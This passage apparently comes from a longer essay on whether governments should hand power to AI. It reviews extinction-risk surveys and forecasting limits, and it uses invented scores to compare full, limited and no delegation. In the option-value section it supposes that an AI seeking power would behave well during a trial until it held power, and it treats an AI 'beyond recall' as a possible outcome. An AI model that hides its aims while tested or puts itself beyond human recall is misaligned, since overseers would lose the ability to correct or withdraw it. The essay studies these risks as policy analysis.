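The AI would have the final say over who governs, because it could block a coup and would control the nuclear weapons, even though politicians would still set taxes and run schools. If it wrongly judged that an elected president was staging a coup, it is unclear who could overrule it. The plan relies on solving alignment first and would be reckless otherwise.

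Writing the story year by year forced the group to think about timing, which a list like Tegmark's would not have required. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that secretly used the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI capable of winning a war. The agreement therefore has to achieve its purpose before then, which is one reason the handover doesn't wait until 2100.

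A vivid story can also limit what its readers consider. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts, one each from people who fear extinction from AI, people who want to accelerate it and people who focus on its present harms. It argues that all three groups treat AI's path as largely fixed, which leaves fewer policies open for discussion. With only one text from each group, this is more an interpretation than a finding. But Astral Codex Ten does sum up the likely outcome in *AI 2027* as "oligarchy or extinction", and a minister who accepted that choice might give little attention to the right to appeal a welfare decision.

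### Why details are persuasive

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. An AI takeover in 2030 using drones is still an AI takeover, so it can't be more likely than an AI takeover of any kind. But it can feel more likely, because the detail explains how the takeover might happen.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the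 ways a suspension could come about.

The effect is large for scenarios with many steps. Suppose Plan A needs seven things to go right, including China's agreement, a lasting treaty, a solution to alignment and voters' acceptance of the handover. If each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all seven would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The plan would probably fail even though each step was likely to succeed.

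The same reasoning doesn't refute the general warning in *AI 2027*. Its exact story almost certainly won't happen, but an AI could take power in many other ways, and their probabilities add up. Dismissing the risk because the drones or the dates seem far-fetched is the opposite mistake.

### A panel of European experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. This is meant to let them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior. A Policy Delphi is designed to bring out disagreements about what should be done rather than reach a consensus.

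*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of experts about European AI policy. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 responded, mostly academics, policymakers and people at think tanks. Of the 22 who took part in the first round, 81% thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Strong global governance of AI by 2030 was considered desirable by 86%, but only 28% thought it likely.

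This gap between what experts want and what they expect is the study's most useful result for judging scenarios. Plan A depends on the kind of international agreement that most of the panel wanted and few expected. However, each person made up almost 5% of the first round, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The researchers also changed the usual procedure by not showing people the first round's full results, and only 12 of the 19 people in the second round had been in the first, so nobody can tell how much the experts learned from each other.

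The question format also affected the answers. The experts rated greater citizen participation as highly desirable, but ranked it last when they had to set priorities. The study covered only how to govern AI, not what would happen if AI governed.

### What do experts say about extinction?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the largest surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the most recent of these. In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences responded, about 15% of those contacted. Different groups of respondents saw different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

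The Forecasting Research Institute studied fewer people in more depth. In 2022 its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They spent months making forecasts, debating in teams and trying to change each other's minds. In a later project, 11 people who worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement.

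| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,321 researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 655 researchers | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 661 researchers | The same, because humans can't control AI | None | 10% |
| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
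| Later project, worried group | Extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Later project, sceptics | Extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |

The medians don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first row, the mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high answers. In the last project, the worried group's probability was more than 160 times as high as the sceptics', and eight weeks of discussion barely changed either group's estimate.

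The AI Impacts figures also contradict each other. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Yet researchers who read the narrower question gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the broader one. They seem to have made the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. The discrepancy on timing is even bigger. In the combined forecast, machines have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but don't reach an even chance of being able to do every job until 2116.

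The superforecasters' good records may not extend to AI. In the tournament they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to take the experts' higher risk estimates a little more seriously. But the institute found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about extinction, so we can't use these results to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. The institute now also regularly surveys several hundred people about the next few years through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which should gradually produce a better record of forecasters' accuracy.

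*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, surveys what experts have said in public instead of polling them. The paper, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), identifies three main views: that whoever first builds superintelligence will dominate the world, that humanity will lose control of it and probably die out, and that AI will replace a lot of human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power.

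The paper's probabilities of extinction come from a list on Wikipedia, which runs from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. Averaging these would be a mistake, because people with striking opinions are more likely to get on such a list and the figures don't all measure the same thing. The list gives 50% for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. But in *My views on "doom"* (2023), he gave 46% to humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI and 20% to most humans dying in that time, neither of which is a forecast of extinction. Two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

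None of these extinction questions covers what would happen if governments put AI in power. AI Impacts' closest question was how worried researchers were about authoritarian rulers using AI to control people, and 73% said this deserved substantial or extreme concern. Their answers are about human rulers and measure worry rather than probability. There is even less evidence on a golden age. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that advanced AI would be "extremely good" for humanity in the long run and a 5% chance that it would be "extremely bad", but that question was also about AI in general.

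### A chain of guesses

Nobody has surveyed experts about AI rule, but one could try to estimate the risk in steps. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) breaks the future of AI into six nested questions, starting with whether superintelligence is possible and going on to whether a dominant AI would be malevolent or benevolent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a similar chain of six steps. The first was 65% for the technology arriving by 2070, and the last was 95% for the resulting loss of power being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying all six gave a total risk of about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Reviewers who estimated the same steps got totals from far below 1% to more than 75%.

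A shorter chain, with invented numbers, shows why this happens:

| Step | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Governments delegate fully to AI | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| People lose control, if governments delegate fully | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Humanity goes extinct, if both of those happen | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.0005 | 0.225 |

The low guesses multiply to 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000, and the high guesses to 22.5%, or more than one in five. The low and high guesses differ by factors of 5, 10 and 9 at the three steps, which multiply to 450. Two reasonable people could therefore disagree moderately at every step and end up with very different estimates of the danger.

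Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle the matter, because two fair ways of finding it give answers that differ by a factor of four. Multiplying the three midpoints gives about 4%, while the geometric mean of the low and high answers is about 1%.

The steps also affect each other. Governments would be less likely to lose control of AI if they gave it full power only after twenty years of careful testing than if they did so in a panic because a rival had. It therefore makes little sense to estimate the second step without deciding why the first happened. The third step depends on which route to extinction the world was on.

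The total also isn't enough for governments to decide whether to delegate, because it includes the chance that they will. They would need the risk of extinction if they do delegate, which is the product of the last two steps and runs from 0.5% to 45%. They would also need the risk under elected governments for comparison, which the chain doesn't estimate.

Writing down each step in the chain is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Two people who gave totals of 0.05% and 22.5% might otherwise never discover that they mainly disagreed about alignment. If research established that the chance of losing control was no more than 0.1, the highest total would fall from 22.5% to 4.5%.

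### Should governments use these estimates?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the risk of extinction from AI shouldn't guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a risk. One is to count similar events in the past, as insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Another is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how many there are and how they move, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

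Forecasters can show good judgement by making many forecasts that turn out well, but this doesn't work for very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 3% chance and another gives each 0.38%. If the first is right, about three of the disasters should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will, so the results would probably show who was better. With a single disaster, both forecasters will look almost perfect if it doesn't happen. If that disaster is extinction and it does happen, nobody will be left to check the forecasts.

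Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. Their political objection, which is similar to Estlund's argument against expert rule, is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can evaluate, and experts' feeling that the risk is 5% isn't such a reason. This objection also applies to anyone who wants to put AI in power because they feel the risk is tiny.

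The usual reply is that refusing to give a probability only hides the guess. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss if an AI system failed. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of failure is more than one in 1,000. A minister who rejects it because the probability is unknowable is acting as if the chance were lower than that, but nobody can question her guess because she hasn't stated it. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) makes the related argument that people need some way to say how likely they think a one-off event is, and that a number is clearer than "fairly unlikely".

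Governments can't avoid guessing, but that doesn't show that they need a precise number or that the available ones are any good. The minister only had to decide whether the chance was above or below one in 1,000, or 0.1%. Almost all of the range from 0.05% to 22.5% is above that, so even a very poor estimate would support buying the safeguard. If a policy were worth its cost only when the risk was above 5%, the same range wouldn't help her decide. The estimates are therefore good enough to justify some cheap precautions but too vague to justify very costly measures by themselves.

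Scenario builders mostly avoid relying on exact probabilities. Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts that no method can reliably predict the future of AI, and recommends using several methods to reduce surprises. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* looks for measures that would be useful in different futures, such as paying government AI experts nearly as much as they could earn in industry.

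Forecasters could also work more on questions that will be settled within a few years. The UAE's deadline for moving half of its government to AI agents is April 2028. Forecasters could estimate now how many of those agents will be able to refuse a permit without an official's approval, and how often people who appeal will win. The answers would be little help in forecasting extinction, but they would replace some of the guesswork about how far governments will delegate. Forecasters who did well would also have a track record on that subject.

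## How should such futures be compared when probabilities are unknown?

Governments have to decide how much power to give AI before anyone can tell them how likely a disaster is. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this kind of situation uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where people can calculate the chances, as in roulette. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) illustrates uncertainty with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. Anyone could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number.

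American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls harms with no reliable probability a blind spot of that method. Decision theorists have proposed several decision criteria for such cases, but these often lead to different choices.

### Three choices and three possible futures

Suppose a country can choose full, limited or no delegation to an AI system. Under full delegation, the AI sets goals and makes final decisions. Under limited delegation, officials can veto its decisions and parliament can end the arrangement. The AI might govern well, have flaws that people could correct, or be beyond recall, meaning that nobody could take full power back from it.

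| Choice | AI rule works | Flawed but correctable | Beyond recall | Worst score | Best score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Limited, revocable delegation | 75 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| No delegation | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 50 |

The scores are invented, with ordinary government today at about 50. Limited delegation scores higher than full delegation when the AI is flawed, because officials catch some of its mistakes. Limited delegation scores only 30 when the AI is beyond recall, because the system does damage before officials withdraw it. No delegation falls to 45 in that case because another country might still hand power to a similar system. Other people could reasonably choose different scores and get a different ranking, so the scores need as much justification as the rules.

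An obvious first step is to discard any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. That doesn't help here, since each choice is best in at least one column of the table. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus on this step but no consensus on what to do next. They also point out that decision theory considers only the possibilities someone has listed. If AI rule could go wrong in a way nobody has imagined, that outcome isn't in the table, so no decision rule will take it into account.

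### Worst cases, best cases and regret

Under the maximin rule, a government chooses the option with the highest worst-case score, which is no delegation. Because only the worst case counts, the government would refuse full delegation even if it scored a million when AI rule works. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes the rule's choices as often too conservative. Sunstein adds that maximin could ruin a society that faced many hazards. The society might spend so much on one catastrophe of unknown probability that it had nothing left for less severe but still terrible hazards with a 90% chance of happening.

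Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite dislike of risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people are ignoring known probabilities, when under real uncertainty the probabilities are unknown.

Under the opposite rule, maximax, a government picks the option with the highest best-case score, which here is full delegation. Sunstein thinks this can be reasonable when the possible loss is small. He gives the example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. A trial of software that ranks road contracts might be a similar case. The objection is that maximax does not take losses into account, so a government following it would delegate fully even if failure meant extinction.

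Minimax regret is a more moderate rule, under which a government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between the score a government gets and the best it could have got in the same circumstances. If AI rule works, a government that delegated nothing gets 50 when it could have had 100, so its regret is 50. If the AI cannot be recalled, a government that delegated fully gets 0 when it could have had 45, so its regret is 45. Limited delegation never has a regret above 25, so it is the best choice under this rule.

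Climate researchers already use this rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes a test of climate policies across 100 model structures. The researchers averaged over uncertain numbers inside each model but did not guess which model was right. They then looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, and this favoured faster cuts in emissions.

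The standard objection is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice among the others. Suppose an adviser proposes handing over everything next week without any testing. This would score 130 if AI rule works, 0 if it is flawed and −20 if it is beyond recall. Its largest regret is 65, so the government rejects it. But including the proposal raises the best possible score when AI rule works to 130, which raises limited delegation's largest regret to 55. Full delegation's largest regret is still 45, so the government should now delegate fully, even though the only change was the addition of an option it rejected.

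Regret also gives a reason to divide cases between people and machines, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows for medical treatments. Suppose an agency knows only that its officials get between 55% and 65% of cases right and that an AI would get between 40% and 90% right. Giving the AI every case risks a regret of 25 points (65 − 40), and giving it none risks 35 (90 − 55). Giving it 35/60 of the cases, or about 58%, minimizes the maximum regret, at about 15 points. Dividing cases this way makes sense for benefit claims, but not for a country's final authority, because giving a superintelligence only part of that authority can't be expected to reduce the damage proportionally.

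### Expected value

Someone who is willing to state probabilities can multiply each score by its probability and add up the results. Let p be the chance that the AI is beyond recall, and split the remaining probability equally between the other two cases. The expected scores are:

- full delegation: 75(1 − p)
- limited delegation: 67.5(1 − p) + 30p
- no delegation: 50(1 − p) + 45p

Full delegation comes out ahead when p is below 20%, limited delegation from there up to about 54%, and no delegation above that.

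Suppose an AI that can no longer be recalled would kill everyone, and extinction scores −1,000 instead of 0. Full delegation is then the better choice only when p is below about 0.7%. Expert groups' median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI range from 0.12% to 20%, so a government could defend either choice by selecting which experts to cite. However, none of these groups was asked about AI rule.

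The maximin, maximax and minimax regret choices all stay the same when 0 becomes −1,000. Supporters of expected value can fairly call this a serious weakness, since a government should care whether the worst outcome is a bad century or the end of humanity.

This calculation assumes that limited delegation carries no risk of extinction. If it had even a 5% chance of causing extinction when the AI is beyond recall, its average score in that column would fall from 30 to −21.5. The option of no delegation would then score better once p passed 21%.

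The main objection to using expected value is that nobody knows the probabilities. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, replied that everybody has probabilities they believe in, which their choices reveal. Sunstein answers that someone could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds.

Another suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence about which is more likely. In the table this favours limited delegation, with 55 points against 50 for full delegation and about 48 for none. But, as with Tegmark's list of futures, splitting one entry into several gives it more weight. If someone replaces "beyond recall" with disempowerment, lock-in and extinction, and gives each the scores "beyond recall" had, their combined probability is three fifths instead of one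 third. The option of no delegation then scores highest, even though there is no new evidence about AI.

### Using a range of probabilities

People who can't give an exact probability can often give a range, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. A range was enough to justify the minister's $10 million safeguard, and it is sometimes enough to decide how much to delegate.

Suppose extinction scores −1,000 and the experts agree only that p is between 1% and 10%. Limited delegation scores best throughout that range, so they don't need to agree on a more precise value of p.

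If the probability range is 0.1% to 10%, full delegation scores best at the bottom and limited delegation at the top. Delegating nothing is never the best option, so the government can drop it, but it needs another rule to choose between the other two. A cautious rule is to compare how badly each could do against the other within the range. Full delegation is ahead by about 6 points at the bottom but behind by about 96 at the top, so limited delegation looks like the better choice.

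Using a range of probabilities still requires someone to choose its ends. An expert who can't say whether the probability is 3% or 4% may find it just as hard to say why it couldn't be 0.01%, so a range wide enough to satisfy everyone often won't rule anything out.

Asking a more capable AI for the probability may not help much. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that today's machine-learning systems will outperform humans when crucial data are missing, such as the results of an option a government didn't choose. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fill that gap.

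### Looking for plans that rarely fail

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the American research organisation RAND described a method they developed, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The method starts with a plan and uses a computer to test it against thousands of possible futures, whereas planners usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the best plan. Analysts look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again.

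RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan did badly mainly when the climate became drier, imported water ran short and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could prepare for this combination without knowing its probability, by watching for those changes and having extra conservation measures ready.

A small version of the method can be applied to the table, using the original score of 0 for full delegation beyond recall and letting p range from 0 to 60%. Limited delegation is then the robust plan, because it is never more than 7.5 points behind the best choice, while full delegation can be 17 points behind and no delegation 25.

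The next step is to look for what would make limited delegation fail. Suppose officials have the legal power to withdraw the AI but can't use it, perhaps because they have dismissed everyone who could do the work. Limited delegation would then score 0 instead of 30 when the AI is beyond recall, and full delegation would have a higher expected score at every value of p below 100%. The case for limited delegation therefore depends on whether officials can withdraw the AI in practice, which makes the protections against lock-in more important than the exact value of p.

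As with scenarios, analysts choose which futures to test, so a plan that succeeds in 90% of them doesn't have a 90% chance of success. They also have to decide what counts as failure, and people who lose their benefits may disagree.

### Precaution against catastrophe

Some philosophers would keep maximin for a few special cases. The usual conditions come from John Rawls, and Stephen Gardiner used them to defend a precautionary principle for regulation. According to Sunstein, Rawls thought maximin most reasonable when three things are true:

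- people can't assign reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain above the minimum they can guarantee;
- the other options could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept.

Gardiner's example is a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Most people would happily give up the extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot. He adds that the threat has to be realistic, or any imagined catastrophe would justify a ban.

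Full delegation to a superintelligence seems to meet the first and third conditions. The second is harder. People in a rich country with honest courts might care little about the difference between 50 and 100, but people whose officials demand bribes for medicine might care a great deal, and it seems unreasonable to expect them to be content with their guaranteed minimum.

Sunstein mostly agrees with this limited use of maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general but makes exceptions for extreme worst cases. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. A government can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. He also notes that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, two favourite examples of the precautionary school, now look badly out of date, which should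 make people careful about adding AI to the list.

The best-known objection also comes from Sunstein, who argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so a government that tried to guard against every one of them would rule out both action and inaction. Banning AI rule might prevent a takeover, but if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, the ban might also leave the world open to an engineered plague.

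In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel proposes two tests for choosing precautions when probabilities are unknown. First, a precaution must be consistent, meaning that it must not threaten harm as serious, and as well supported by evidence, as the harm it is meant to prevent. Second, among the precautions that pass, a government should prefer the least costly. Starting a war to stop another country from delegating to AI would fail the first test. Requiring a human to authorise missile launches would probably pass both. But someone still has to judge which threats have enough evidence behind them, and people disagree about whether extinction from AI is one of them.

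A compromise is to set a floor and do as well as possible above it. Sunstein cites experiments on sharing out income in which most people chose this approach over helping only the worst off or just raising the average. If the government rejects any choice that could score below 25, it can't choose full delegation, and limited delegation is better than none unless p is above 54%. If the floor is 40, the only option left is no delegation. Much of the argument is then about where to set the floor.

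### The value of being able to change course

A reversible choice is worth more than its score indicates, because people may learn something and act on it. Economists call this extra value option value. Suppose the government tries limited delegation for two years, learns what sort of AI it has, and then makes the best choice for the remaining eight years of a decade. If AI rule works, this plan scores 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 100 = 95. It scores 60 if the AI is flawed and 42 if the AI cannot be recalled.

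When p is 10%, trying first has an expected score of about 74, compared with 67.5 for delegating fully at once and about 64 for keeping delegation limited for the whole decade. In this example, trying first beats immediate full delegation whatever p is.

The benefit depends on what the trial can reveal. Two years may be enough to find out whether software awards road contracts sensibly, but an AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it had that power. If a dangerous AI always passed the trial and the government then delegated fully, trying first would beat permanently limited delegation only when p was below 29%, or below about 1% if extinction scores −1,000.

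Waiting can also do harm. Sunstein quotes American government guidance that lets agencies put off a decision until they have more data but warns that delay has drawbacks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but would die if the surgery were delayed too long.

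As a rough example of how long to wait, suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone if people launch it today, safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. Waiting a year raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%, which offsets the deaths. In the second year the improvement is only 2.2%, so waiting longer isn't worth it. In Bostrom's fuller model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The model includes only people alive today, and including future generations would justify waiting much longer.

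Delay is easier to defend for AI rule than for AI medicine, which doesn't require AI to be in power. Delaying lets a country change its mind later, which irrevocable delegation would prevent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones cites a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible.

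### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones has also asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1%. He uses the model to work out how long people should run the AI before they stop.

American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption of roughly $40,000. If another year of AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, it costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption and brings a gain of 10%, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times their annual consumption. If the risk were 2% a year, the cost would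 be 12% from the start, and they should never begin.

How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula, u = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), in which c is consumption compared with today, ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and u measures how good life is. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c. Choosing ū to match today's value of life gives these results:

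| Consumption compared with today | How good life is if γ = 1 (6 + ln c) | How good life is if γ = 2 (7 − 1/c) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

When γ is 1, greater wealth keeps improving life, slowly but without limit, so people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the benefits of wealth level off at 7, so people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk of extinction. After that, more wealth would improve their lives too little to justify the added risk.

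In a second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and in return consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%. It would raise the quality of life from 6 to 7, a gain worth a risk of at most one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually provide about half of that gain, which halves the risk worth taking.

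The last column is so different because longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones assumes that people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1% a year. A life is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 discounted years. If AI halves the death rate, a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A 75% chance of 67 discounted years is worth about 50, so longer lives alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction, even if nobody got any richer.

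Bostrom calculates that if people alive today have 40 years left on average and a superintelligence could give them 1,400, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of universal death is below 97%. At that risk, the remaining 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years. But few people would swap 40 fairly safe years for a 3% chance of 1,400. Discounting future years by 3% a year lowers the break-even risk to about 44%. Bostrom presents the 97% as the result of a very simple model, and his later models account for discounting and the falling value of extra years.

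Jones's model leaves out safety research and the possibility of waiting for it. Houlden's extension, *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), adds the option to pause. Houlden later found an error in the code, and the corrected version supports pausing in some cases where the original did not.

Jones and Bostrom both ask whether to use powerful AI, not whether to let it govern. Suppose an elected government with good AI could make people ten times richer, and AI rule could make them a hundred times richer. On the curve with γ = 2, choosing AI rule over the elected government would raise the quality of life from 6.9 to 6.99, which would justify an extra extinction risk of about 1.3%. If both governments could offer the same cures, longer lives would add nothing to the case for AI rule.

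Jones also points out that people with low incomes gain more from growth, so they may be willing to take larger risks than rich people. But extinction would kill both groups, so neither can take the risk alone.

### Counting future generations

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have come later. If a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 100 million lives on average.

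How much these lives count depends partly on discounting. At 3% a year, one life today is worth as much as 2.6 million lives in 500 years. That is hard to defend, since people in 2526 will presumably value their lives as much as we value ours. But without discounting, the future can outweigh everything else. In Jones's model, as the discount rate approaches zero, the extinction risk worth taking for infinite wealth also approaches zero.

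The result reverses if AI also lengthens lives. Jones finds that if AI halves the death rate and there is very little discounting, people should accept an extinction risk of more than 90%, even when γ is 3. This is partly because the population grows when fewer people die, and the model counts every additional life as a benefit. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year but each lives twice as long. Someone who cares only about total years lived should accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange for those longer lives. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that only the total matters.

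In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on concern for future generations alone, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Jones's 2025 paper reaches a similar conclusion. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, after allowing for how little the spending might achieve and without counting future generations. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP by limiting economic activity during Covid-19, which had a death rate of about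 0.3%.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Suppose someone claims that full delegation has a one-in-a-billion chance of creating a happy civilisation across the whole galaxy, which scores a trillion. This adds 1,000 points to the expected value of full delegation and outweighs everything else in the table. Then someone else claims an equal chance of endless torture, which scores minus two trillion and makes full delegation look terrible. Neither has offered any evidence. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of vast outcomes decide everything.

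One remedy is to put an upper limit on value, as Jones's formula does when γ is 2. But near the limit, saving another billion people would add almost no value. Another remedy is to ignore any chance below, say, one in a million. But a country with 10,000 automated systems, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, would then ignore them all, although together they create an annual risk of about one in 200.

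Some philosophers think fanaticism may be less bad than the alternatives. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), considers a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay off than the last but with a vastly bigger prize. It seems reasonable to prefer each gamble to the one before it, but after enough steps, someone who does so has swapped a guaranteed benefit for a minuscule chance of an enormous one. To avoid this, they have to refuse one of the swaps, however large the prize.

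Nobody has a fully satisfactory solution to the problem of fanaticism, but it doesn't affect most arguments about AI rule. A 1% chance of extinction isn't tiny, and people insure their houses against less likely fires. Fanaticism becomes a problem when someone defends a policy with a probability that no evidence could raise or lower.

### Cluelessness

Even a government that knew how to weigh the distant future might have no idea how its choices would affect that future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two versions of this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). The first is fairly harmless. If you help someone cross the road, you delay a few drivers, which may change when their children are conceived, and one of those children could become a tyrant. But you have no more reason to expect a tyrant if you help than if you don't, so you can ignore the possibility.

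The second version, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, arises when there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Suppose a council is considering AI for its housing applications. Using it might teach officials how to supervise such systems while the stakes are low, which could make a later disaster less likely. It might also get people used to obeying machines and leave the council without trained staff, which could make a disaster more likely. These effects don't cancel out the way the drivers' children do, and either could matter more than all the housing decisions the council will ever make combined.

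If the council assigns a wide range of probabilities instead of a single number, using the AI may look better at one end of the range and worse at the other. Greaves considers describing the problem this way but finds it uncomfortable, because it could make almost any choice permissible. Ignoring the distant effects would make the decision easier, but this is hard to justify if they are the largest effects.

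Cluelessness about long-term effects weakens any argument for or against AI rule that depends on what will happen in a thousand years. It doesn't favour leaving things as they are, since the long-term effects of refusing AI are just as hard to predict. A council that lets AI allocate housing could still measure whether applicants get homes sooner and keep enough housing officers to take the work back.
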